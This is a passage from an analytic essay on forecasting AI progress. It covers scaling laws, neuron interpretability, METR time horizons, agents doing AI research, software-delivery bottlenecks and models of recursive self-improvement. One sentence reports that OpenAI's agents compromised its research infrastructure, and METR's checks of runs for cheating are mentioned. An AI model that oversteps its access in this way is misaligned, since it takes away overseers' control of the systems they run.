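GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

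Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 0.6, its top guess is always right and its loss is 0.51. A second model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten, but the tenth time it gives that token only 0.3 and a wrong token more. Its top guess is wrong 10 percent of the time, yet its loss is only 0.13.

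A company could also deliberately make its loss look worse without weakening the product. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagined a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to tokens that do occur. They still thought a limit on perplexity would help if competent auditors checked for such tricks.

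Developers have sometimes predicted skills as well as loss. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation to correctly predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But OpenAI could not predict every skill. Larger models had been doing worse on a test of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

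Skills are hard to forecast partly because many tasks count as solved only if every part is right. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed how this can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model is adding numbers and the answer has five digits. If it gets each digit right half the time, it gets the whole answer right 3 percent of the time. If it gets each digit right 90 percent of the time, it gets the whole answer right 59 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per digit this rises to 95 percent. Someone who tracked only complete answers would see the ability appear from almost nothing.

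Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested another reason in the same year. Suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, that a network learns the most common pieces first, and that the *k*th most common piece appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). Once the network has learned *n* pieces, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, the same form as the terms in Chinchilla's formula. The total error then falls smoothly even though the network learns each piece suddenly. If this is right, we can't use the formula to predict which piece the network will learn next, because that depends on the details of the text.

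Commenting on OpenAI's chart, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. That seems fair of the chart as a whole, although people have forecast particular benchmarks. Even the link between loss and average ability isn't stable, since METR found that the rise in capability scores did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as the fall in loss did.

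### Very wide networks and singular models

Scaling laws describe what happens without explaining why. Mathematicians have tried to derive the behaviour of neural networks from first principles, and some of their results help developers choose a design.

In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues studied networks with infinitely many units in each layer. Each weight in such a network needs to move only a tiny distance during training, so the output changes almost in proportion to the changes in the weights, which makes the mathematics solvable. The error separates into independent patterns, and a pattern with learning rate *r* shrinks in proportion to e^(−rt) over a training time *t*. When a pattern with a rate of 1 has shrunk to 5 percent of its original size, a pattern with a rate of 0.01 still has 97 percent left. But a network in this limit never develops new internal features, such as units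 that detect edges or names, and real networks depend on those.

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues found a different way to widen a network so that it still learns features, and they derived a practical rule from it. Each unit adds up signals from the *n* units in the layer before it. If training moves all *n* weights by the same step in a helpful direction, the total effect is *n* times that of moving one weight, so the step should be proportional to 1/*n*. A developer can find the best step for a layer of 256 units and divide it by 16 for a layer of 4,096.

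The researchers tried this in 2022, tuning the training settings on a model with 40 million weights and then using them for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than OpenAI's published GPT-3 of the same size, and the tuning took only 7 percent as much computation as one full training run. This is a clear case of builders using mathematics to make decisions before they build, but the mathematics covers only the training settings and doesn't predict what the finished model will be able to do.

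Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, accounts for the many different sets of weights that make a network behave identically. Standard statistics penalises a model for every adjustable number, which overstates the complexity of a network. Suppose a model's output depends only on the product of two weights, *a* and *b*, and the correct product is zero. The model is then perfect whenever either weight is zero. Watanabe replaced the number of weights with a learning coefficient, λ, which measures how fast the region of nearly perfect settings shrinks as the allowed error gets smaller. In an ordinary model with two weights, λ is half the number of weights, or 1, but in this example it is ½.

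With *n* training examples, the theory favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n,

where *L* is the average error per example. Suppose a crude solution has an error 0.001 higher than an accurate one, but a λ that is lower by 100. The crude solution wins until *n* reaches about 1.4 million, when the accurate one takes over. Such switches may explain why networks sometimes improve in stages, and researchers have used estimates of λ to identify stages in the training of small language models. But Watanabe's results are about an ideal learner that weighs up all possible settings, and actual training follows a single path through them. Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model.

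Simon, Kunin and colleagues argued in 2026 that a scientific theory of deep learning is coming. They based their case on work like this, along with scaling laws, simplified networks that mathematicians can solve, and patterns that very different networks share. They expect the theory to describe things like the course of training, the statistics of a network's weights and its overall performance. That would be a large step beyond fitted curves, but developers might still be unable to tell in advance whether a model will be good at planning a company's strategy.

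### Does each neuron have one job?

Another approach is to study what the parts of a trained network do. The natural parts to examine are its neurons, the units that combine incoming signals and pass on a result. Researchers mostly gave up on studying individual neurons because many seemed to have several unrelated functions. In one image recogniser, a neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons wherever those concepts don't interfere with each other.

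In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share, *Media Monitor* (2026) reported. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of that early network. In a network with later design improvements but the same size and training images, he found 99 to 100 percent of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He estimated that about 90 percent of neurons in language models have one main job if one counts their positive and negative signals separately. He called all this a working hypothesis.

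Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, tested a related idea in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron that is active in passages about a password-cracking program and about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A single fact usually involves many neurons, but most of them represent something related to it.

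Knowing what a neuron does has some practical use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose.

The number of neurons involved is a bigger problem than working out what each one does. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study from Goodfire, found that only a small share of the neurons in one model matter for any one token. Keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same standard to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed for each token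 grew about twentyfold. Someone trying to follow a large model's reasoning would therefore have far more neurons to track, even if each had an obvious job.

Chris Potts of Stanford thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch. *Media Monitor* also reported an estimate by Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Even if Cammarata is right, the findings concern networks that already exist. They could help developers find faults, but a developer can't inspect a model's neurons before training it.

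### The Wrights' tables and scaling laws

Scaling laws, like the Wrights' tables, let people design something large from tests on small models. The Wrights and AI developers also both started from published numbers that turned out to be wrong, and improved on them by running many cheap experiments, without first having to explain the underlying cause. In this respect premise 2 no longer describes AI very well, because developers can predict something important about a model before they build it.

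The analogy is weaker in what the numbers measure. The Wrights wanted lift, which they could calculate from their tables, and they could find out how much they needed by weighing the glider and its pilot. Customers want a model that can write a program or check a contract, and prediction error is only an indirect guide to that. Nobody knows how low the error would have to be for human-level AI, or how low it can go. Of the four tests for a theory of intelligence, scaling laws do well on being practical to calculate with, fairly well on predicting how much improvement a change will bring, and poorly on predicting capability.

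The tables also covered dozens of wing shapes, so the brothers could compare designs they had not yet built at full size. A scaling law usually covers only one design and training method. Developers can fit a new law for each idea and compare the curves, which reduces the computing needed for the search, but someone must first think of the idea. Developers must also hope that an advantage in small models holds in large ones, as the Wrights did with their model wings.

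## Did slow software engineering hold AI back?

Today's AI developers can forecast a model's prediction error but have no theory of what the model will be able to do. According to the Windows objection, a field without such a theory should move slowly. Anyone who accepted the objection in 2000 or 2011 could have predicted that AI, being software, would improve no faster than software projects in general, and that machines would not match people until somebody found a theory of intelligence.

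Kurzweil gave a fairly generous estimate of the general pace, a doubling of programmers' productivity every six years. At that rate, productivity would have grown by about half between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and November 2026. The prediction about theory is harder to judge because hardly anyone put a date on it, and the date Allen and Greaves chose, 2045, is a long way off. But Vinge named one early sign, that people in his Age of Failed Dreams would go on making programs much as they did in 2007.

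### A work week

METR expresses the ability of AI as a length of time, by a method that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. It pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do self-contained tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security as fast as they can. Each task has a clear goal that a computer can check. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. An AI agent, a model with tools that works through many steps by itself, then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

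p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here *p* is the chance that the agent completes a task, *t* is the task's length for a person, and *b* controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the agent would complete half of 40-hour tasks, 80 percent of 10-hour tasks and 29 percent of 100-hour tasks. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

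The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The horizon is also an average over very uneven results. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, it solved about a third of the tasks near that length every time, failed another third every time, and solved the rest some of the time.

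In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50 percent horizon was 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. METR published its latest results a year later in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, that is nearly 700 times GPT-4's horizon. A horizon ten times as long doesn't necessarily make anyone ten times as productive, so this number isn't directly comparable to Kurzweil's factor of 1.5. But the prediction was about how fast AI would improve, and it was badly wrong about that.

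The exact horizons are uncertain. METR's earlier set of 228 tasks had only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set, and it has since added longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every case.

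A tenfold increase in AI's time horizon is also harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, while above 30 minutes, longer tasks are steadily harder. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early progress was easier than it looked, but most of the progress since 2025 has been in the range where longer tasks are harder.

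### Proofs and judgement

Like the programs that worried Parnas and Lanier, a mathematical proof can be very long, and one wrong step can ruin it. If brittleness were going to stop AI, mathematics would be a likely place to see it.

AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was proved with AI in November 2026. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. It proved the main result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

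In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, but accepted that AI can now solve major problems. Their complaint fits LeCun's account of how technology develops, in which people get results before they understand them.

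Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. Developers have used reinforcement learning to make models better at mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers automatically. This is harder for work where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. METR included some tasks of this kind in its November tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

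Human-level AI had not arrived by late 2026. Models were better than nearly everyone at proving theorems but still worse than METR's staff at designing a useful test. No theory predicted this combination, and the field does not seem to need a theory before it can make progress.

### Agents at work in the laboratories

Vinge's symptom has largely disappeared, at least inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people had worked. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

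The same report contains some evidence that software trouble had been slowing AI research. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions, apparently because agents had become good at finding the faults. Software also caused a new kind of delay in July, when OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, a much shorter delay than the objection predicted.

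In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimated how often agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gave these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. That software has to work with a lot of other software and stay fast when many people use it at once. Writing it is closer to the traditional programming that the objection is about, which may be why agents found it hard.

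METR's curve gives a rough estimate of the agents' reliability. If typical tasks in the two bands took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon hardly moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. A curve based on two points is crude, and the 80 percent figures lie far outside the range of the data. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached a similar result. Naam compared OpenAI's internal data with a benchmark-based estimate that the best models had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. That estimate was 133 times the horizon for work inside OpenAI, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

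Several things could explain such a large gap. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, so a new contractor could do them, while a researcher's request may depend on months of shared history. OpenAI's percentages also exclude tasks that an agent finished after a person intervened, and in the first half of 2026 over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. Some requests may also be impossible, and if a quarter of them are, no agent can complete more than 75 percent. Naam is right that a long horizon on a benchmark doesn't show that an agent can work alone for that long in an office, but the 12-minute figure probably understates what the agents can do.

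The curve also shows that accumulating errors don't make long tasks as hopeless for OpenAI's agents as a simple calculation suggests. If an agent gets through 16 minutes of work correctly 80 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent and can't be repaired, it should complete only about 16 percent of tasks that take 2.2 hours, because each contains about eight such stretches. By the same curve, OpenAI's agents completed half of them. They may have noticed and repaired many of their mistakes, or they may be good at some tasks and bad at others, almost regardless of length.

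METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and staff interviews to examine whether all this speeds up AI research as a whole. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the finding is right, AI is now speeding up the work that software difficulties were supposed to hold back.

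### Twice the code, a third more releases

Outside the laboratories, there is good evidence that software is still slow to reach its users even when AI writes code quickly.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (changes that developers propose to a shared program) per developer did double. The share that the firm later reverted did not rise, which is evidence that the extra code wasn't mostly rubbish. But developers under orders to produce more can split one change into two, and a firm reverts only the mistakes that somebody notices. The study measures code entering the firm's programs, which doesn't show whether customers got better programs.

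Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match.

A variant of Brooks's arithmetic shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose coding takes up a fraction *f* of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding *g* times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

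1 / (1 − f + f/g).

An increase of 180 percent makes *g* 2.8, and a 30 percent rise in releases then implies that *f* is about 0.36. Even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56 percent, because people would still have to do the other 64 percent of the work, such as deciding what the program should do, testing it, getting approval and preparing it for users. The estimate is rough, since some of the extra activity may be waste. If AI really only doubled the speed of coding, *f* would be 0.46.

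Reviewing code is one of the likely bottlenecks. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) gives a simple model of what happens when programmers, or their agents, produce more changes than reviewers can read. Its illustrative values are that each change relies on five facts about the project, each fact has a 5 percent chance of being out of date, and a reviewer who reads a change that relies on an outdated fact catches the problem 80 percent of the time. If reviewers can read 100 changes a week and programmers produce 100, about 23 rely on an outdated fact, and the reviewers catch about 18 of those and miss about 5. If programmers produce 200, about 45 rely on an outdated fact, but the reviewers still catch only about 18, so about 27 get through, which is six times as many before rounding.

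Nobody has measured those values, and an outdated fact doesn't always make a change wrong. The steady share of reverted changes at He's firm gives no sign of such a surge, though reversions would miss problems that surface years later. But the model does show that a firm must choose between releasing changes that nobody has read and holding them back until somebody has time to read them. If it holds them back, activity rises but releases don't. Better automatic checks would ease the problem, but someone still has to know what the program is supposed to do.

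Downloads may lag simply because demand is limited. AI can help a developer write another sleep-tracking app, but it doesn't give people more reason to install it. A unifying theory of software wouldn't remove that limit either.

Charette's November 2025 warning that AI coding tools would not soon rescue large software projects has held up fairly well. AI has improved far faster than software delivery, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were just another large program.

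### Who expected too little?

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, by a small margin.

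The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score only 32 percent by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 94 percent by September. Revenue also depends on prices and marketing, so it measures ability less directly than the mathematics scores do.

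People who study AI closely made the same kind of mistake. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50 percent time horizon of any model by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she suspected that progress had sped up, so she guessed 24, with an 80 percent chance that the answer would be below about 40. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The time horizon that METR reported in November, a work week, is right at the top of her range. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR later estimated a factor of about two.

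These forecasters mostly extrapolated from AI's recent progress, which was already much faster than that of ordinary software, and they still guessed too low. A forecast based on the record of software projects like Windows would have been much further off. However, eighteen months is a short period, and forecasters who have just underestimated a trend can easily overcorrect.

### Keeping the premise and losing the forecast

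Premise 1 still holds, since large projects continue to run late and fail, as Charette documented. The studies of programmers suggest that much of the delay has little to do with typing code. Premise 2 also remains a fair description of large systems, because no one has found a general theory of them.

The events of 2023 to 2026 contradict Premise 3, or at least its assumption that building a mind would be like writing Windows. Developers did not have to write each ability into the models by hand, so the pace of hand-written software was a poor guide to the pace of AI. Software engineering problems, such as broken experiments and insecure infrastructure, slowed AI research in places, but by much less than the objection required.

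Scaling laws gave companies reason to expect better models from larger training runs, and few would have spent so much without them. A defender of the objection might therefore answer that developers did have a theory, and that progress became fast only once they had it. But the objection also assumed that no adequate theory would arrive in time. Either scaling laws count as an adequate theory, in which case one arrived by 2020, or AI made its fastest progress without one.

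The better defence is that human-level AI does not exist yet, so nobody has refuted the prediction that it needs a theory first. METR's tests of judgement give this defence some support. But the prediction used to cover nearly everything people do with their minds, including proving theorems and writing programs. Anyone who still holds it has to explain which of the remaining abilities need a theory, and why choosing a research direction should need one when proving the Riemann hypothesis did not.

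## Could software difficulty still stop AI short of superintelligence?

People who accept that developers can build human-level AI may still doubt that superintelligence will follow. Each improvement could be harder to program than the last, so an AI that designs its own successors might make smaller and smaller gains and then level off. This version of the objection doesn't assume that anyone writes a mind by hand, so recent progress has done little to weaken it. Finding a better way to train a network is also a software problem, and it may get harder as the easy methods run out, much as Allen and Greaves expected brain research to.

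### Naam's square law

In his 2014 essay *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam answered Vinge's prediction that each generation of AI would design a smarter one in less time. Naam's main example was chemistry. A dollar bought trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, but chemists could still calculate the exact behavior of only the smallest molecules, because the computation required grows far faster than the molecule. Even with the fastest approximate methods, a molecule twice as large takes four times as much computation. Naam asked what would happen if the work of designing a mind also grew with the square of its intelligence.

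In the original version of his post, he concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. This figure follows if a designer of ability 1 can produce an intelligence of 1 in a given time. A designer of ability 2 does twice the work in that time, but twice the work produces only √2 times the intelligence, which is about 1.41, or 71 percent of the designer's own.

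But the team in the example had an ability of 1 and produced an AI of 2, so a designer of ability *x* must produce an intelligence of 2√*x*. The first AI then designs one of 2√2, or about 2.83, a gain of 41 percent. The next reaches 3.36, a gain of 19 percent, and the one after that 3.67, a gain of 9 percent. The series approaches 4 but never passes it, because 2√4 is 4. Naam's updated post gives the corrected gains as 40 and then 19 percent, "topping out at an overall doubling".

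With this correction, the AIs improve up to a ceiling instead of getting worse. That ceiling is four times the ability of the whole team that built the first AI, and a machine that good at research would probably count as a superintelligence. Naam's model is therefore an argument against runaway growth more than against superintelligence. He said as much in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a published debate with Dvorsky, where he was certain that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle but thought they were much further off than enthusiasts believed.

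Naam also cited Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores worked on designing better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. This loop helped to sustain Moore's law, but the doublings did not speed up. However, the chips only gave Intel's engineers better tools and did not replace the engineers, so most of the thinking in the loop still happened at human speed.

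### Copies, chips and approximate answers

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, replied to Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He pointed out that an AI can't be limited to designing something 70 percent as intelligent as itself, because it could copy itself. This refutes the original figure but not the corrected one, since a copy is no smarter than the AI that made it.

Copies matter more as extra workers. If *k* copies do *k* times the work of one, they produce an intelligence of 2√(*kx*), and the ceiling rises from 4 to 4*k*, or 40 for ten copies. If the number of copies doubled with every generation, there would be no ceiling, and intelligence would eventually double each generation too. Assuming that work grows in proportion to the number of copies is generous to Branwen, because ten workers rarely do ten times the work of one. Lenat found that larger teams got less done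 on Cyc, and identical copies would tend to get stuck on the same problems.

Copies also need chips to run on. Branwen's more important complaint was that Naam held computing power fixed. In this model, doubling chip speed helps exactly as much as doubling the number of copies. Either way, the ceiling depends on how much hardware the AI's owners can buy, so money, factories and electricity partly determine it.

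Naam's ceiling also comes from an assumption that neither of them discussed, which is that every designer starts from nothing and has the same amount of time. Real developers build on earlier work. Suppose the square law is right but the work accumulates. An AI of ability *x* then needs extra work proportional to *x* to gain one more point, and it works at a rate proportional to *x*. Each point therefore takes the same amount of time, so intelligence rises by the same number of points every year for as long as the law holds, with neither a ceiling nor an explosion.

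It is also unclear why the square law should hold. Branwen noted that proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people can often settle for less. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of a hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Protein folding was another of Naam's examples. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them, without solving the equations Naam had in mind. These examples don't show that designing better AI is easy. But Naam offered the square law only as an analogy, and Branwen's examples show that an analogy with exact calculation is a poor guide to how hard it is.

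### Fishing in a deep pond

Research gets harder in many fields, and the philosopher David Thorstad made this central to his case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He accepted for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but denied that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement until it was orders of magnitude greater than the average person's. He argued that such growth would be extraordinary and that its defenders had offered only weak evidence for it.

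Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into that research. Thorstad thought AI researchers would face the same trouble, because it comes from the difficulty of the remaining problems and not from who works on them.

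He also raised the problem of bottlenecks. If a tenth of the work of improving an AI can't be sped up, the whole can become at most ten times faster, by the same arithmetic as Brooks's forecast. The parts that can't be sped up might include building factories, mining materials and generating power.

Another of his reasons was that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in ability. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, computing power grew exponentially while ratings rose only linearly.

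The example of chess is less reassuring than it seems, because a rating is not an amount of skill that one can meaningfully double. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. Branwen compared Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 with the 3,358 of a leading chess program in 2016. The program's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94.

If there are no draws, the program would win a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time. A linear rise in ratings was enough to take computers from losing to the world champion to beating him almost every time. Similarly, people have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and can do vastly more, even if each extra neuron helped less than the one before.

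Thorstad also sets a very demanding standard, growth through several orders of magnitude, which superintelligence as usually defined does not require. He acknowledged that falling returns may not be a serious problem for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His argument is much stronger against predictions of almost unlimited intelligence within months than against the possibility of an AI that outdoes every human scientist and then improves slowly.

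### The ratio r

Falling returns don't by themselves show that progress will slow, because AI would also increase the amount of research. What matters is which effect is larger. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that each side write down its assumptions about the returns on thinking as curves, so that history could prove some of them wrong. Economists who study growth already had a suitable equation, which for software is

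growth rate of *A* = *c* × *S*^λ / *A*^β.

*A* is the software's efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work it does with a given amount of computing power, and *S* is the amount of research per year. The exponent λ measures how much additional research helps, and it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves, and *c* is a constant.

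The ratio *r* = λ/β is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

In a simple case, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. The next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the first. With *r* = 0.7 that is 2.69 times as much, and since the AI now works twice as fast, the doubling takes 1.35 times as long. With *r* = 1.4 it needs only 1.64 times as much research and takes 0.82 times as long.

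| | r = 0.7 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 16.2 months | 9.8 months |
| Third doubling | 21.7 months | 8.1 months |
| Fourth doubling | 29.3 months | 6.6 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 53 years | 4.8 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. In the right-hand column, infinitely many doublings would take only about 5.6 years. That is impossible, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. In the left-hand column, progress becomes very slow but never stops. Naam's square law corresponds to an *r* of 0.5, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Falling returns of this kind would delay superintelligence without making it infeasible, and the delay might be short if AI needed only two or three more doublings.

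The equation also leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. A better training method can't contribute to research until someone has trained a model with it, which may take months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this "generation time" as a neglected factor, and concludes that growth towards infinity at a definite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth can still be faster than exponential without this happening, for instance if every generation takes six months but each brings a larger percentage gain than the last.

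### What is r for AI?

Thorstad's figures for computer chips give a first estimate of *r*. If the number of transistors doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21.5 times, while research increased eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. The ratio gives an *r* of about 5, far above 1. Chips are one of the best-known examples of ideas getting harder to find, yet with an *r* this high, progress could still accelerate if chips could do the research and build the factories themselves. So *r* can be high even when research productivity is falling. This estimate may not apply to AI software, though, because it is for hardware and the number of transistors doesn't measure intelligence.

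The evidence for software is thinner. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI compared the growth of research with improvements in several kinds of program. They estimated *r* at about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program. These estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, and neither is for language models.

The uncertainty in each figure is large too. In earlier work, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computing needed to train an image recogniser to a given accuracy had halved about every nine months, but their 95 percent interval ran from 4 to 25 months. If research growth is held fixed and only this halving time varies, an *r* of 1.4 could be anything from 0.5 to 3.2. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden reviewed the available evidence and estimated a median *r* of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Their median makes acceleration slightly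 more likely than not, but the data don't settle whether it would happen.

*r* may also change over time. Developers may find many easy improvements soon after AI takes over the research and then run short of them, as Thorstad would expect, and there is a limit to how efficient a program can be.

### Would researchers run out of computing power?

These estimates mostly come from years in which laboratories were adding both researchers and computers. Some of the progress credited to researchers' ideas may therefore have come from the extra computers used to test them. If AI greatly increases research effort without a matching increase in computers, progress could be slower than *r* suggests.

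A common model weights thinking and experiments equally, so effective research is proportional to the square root of each. Four times as much thinking with the same chips then doubles the research. An *r* of 1.4 effectively becomes 0.7, so progress slows down instead of speeding up.

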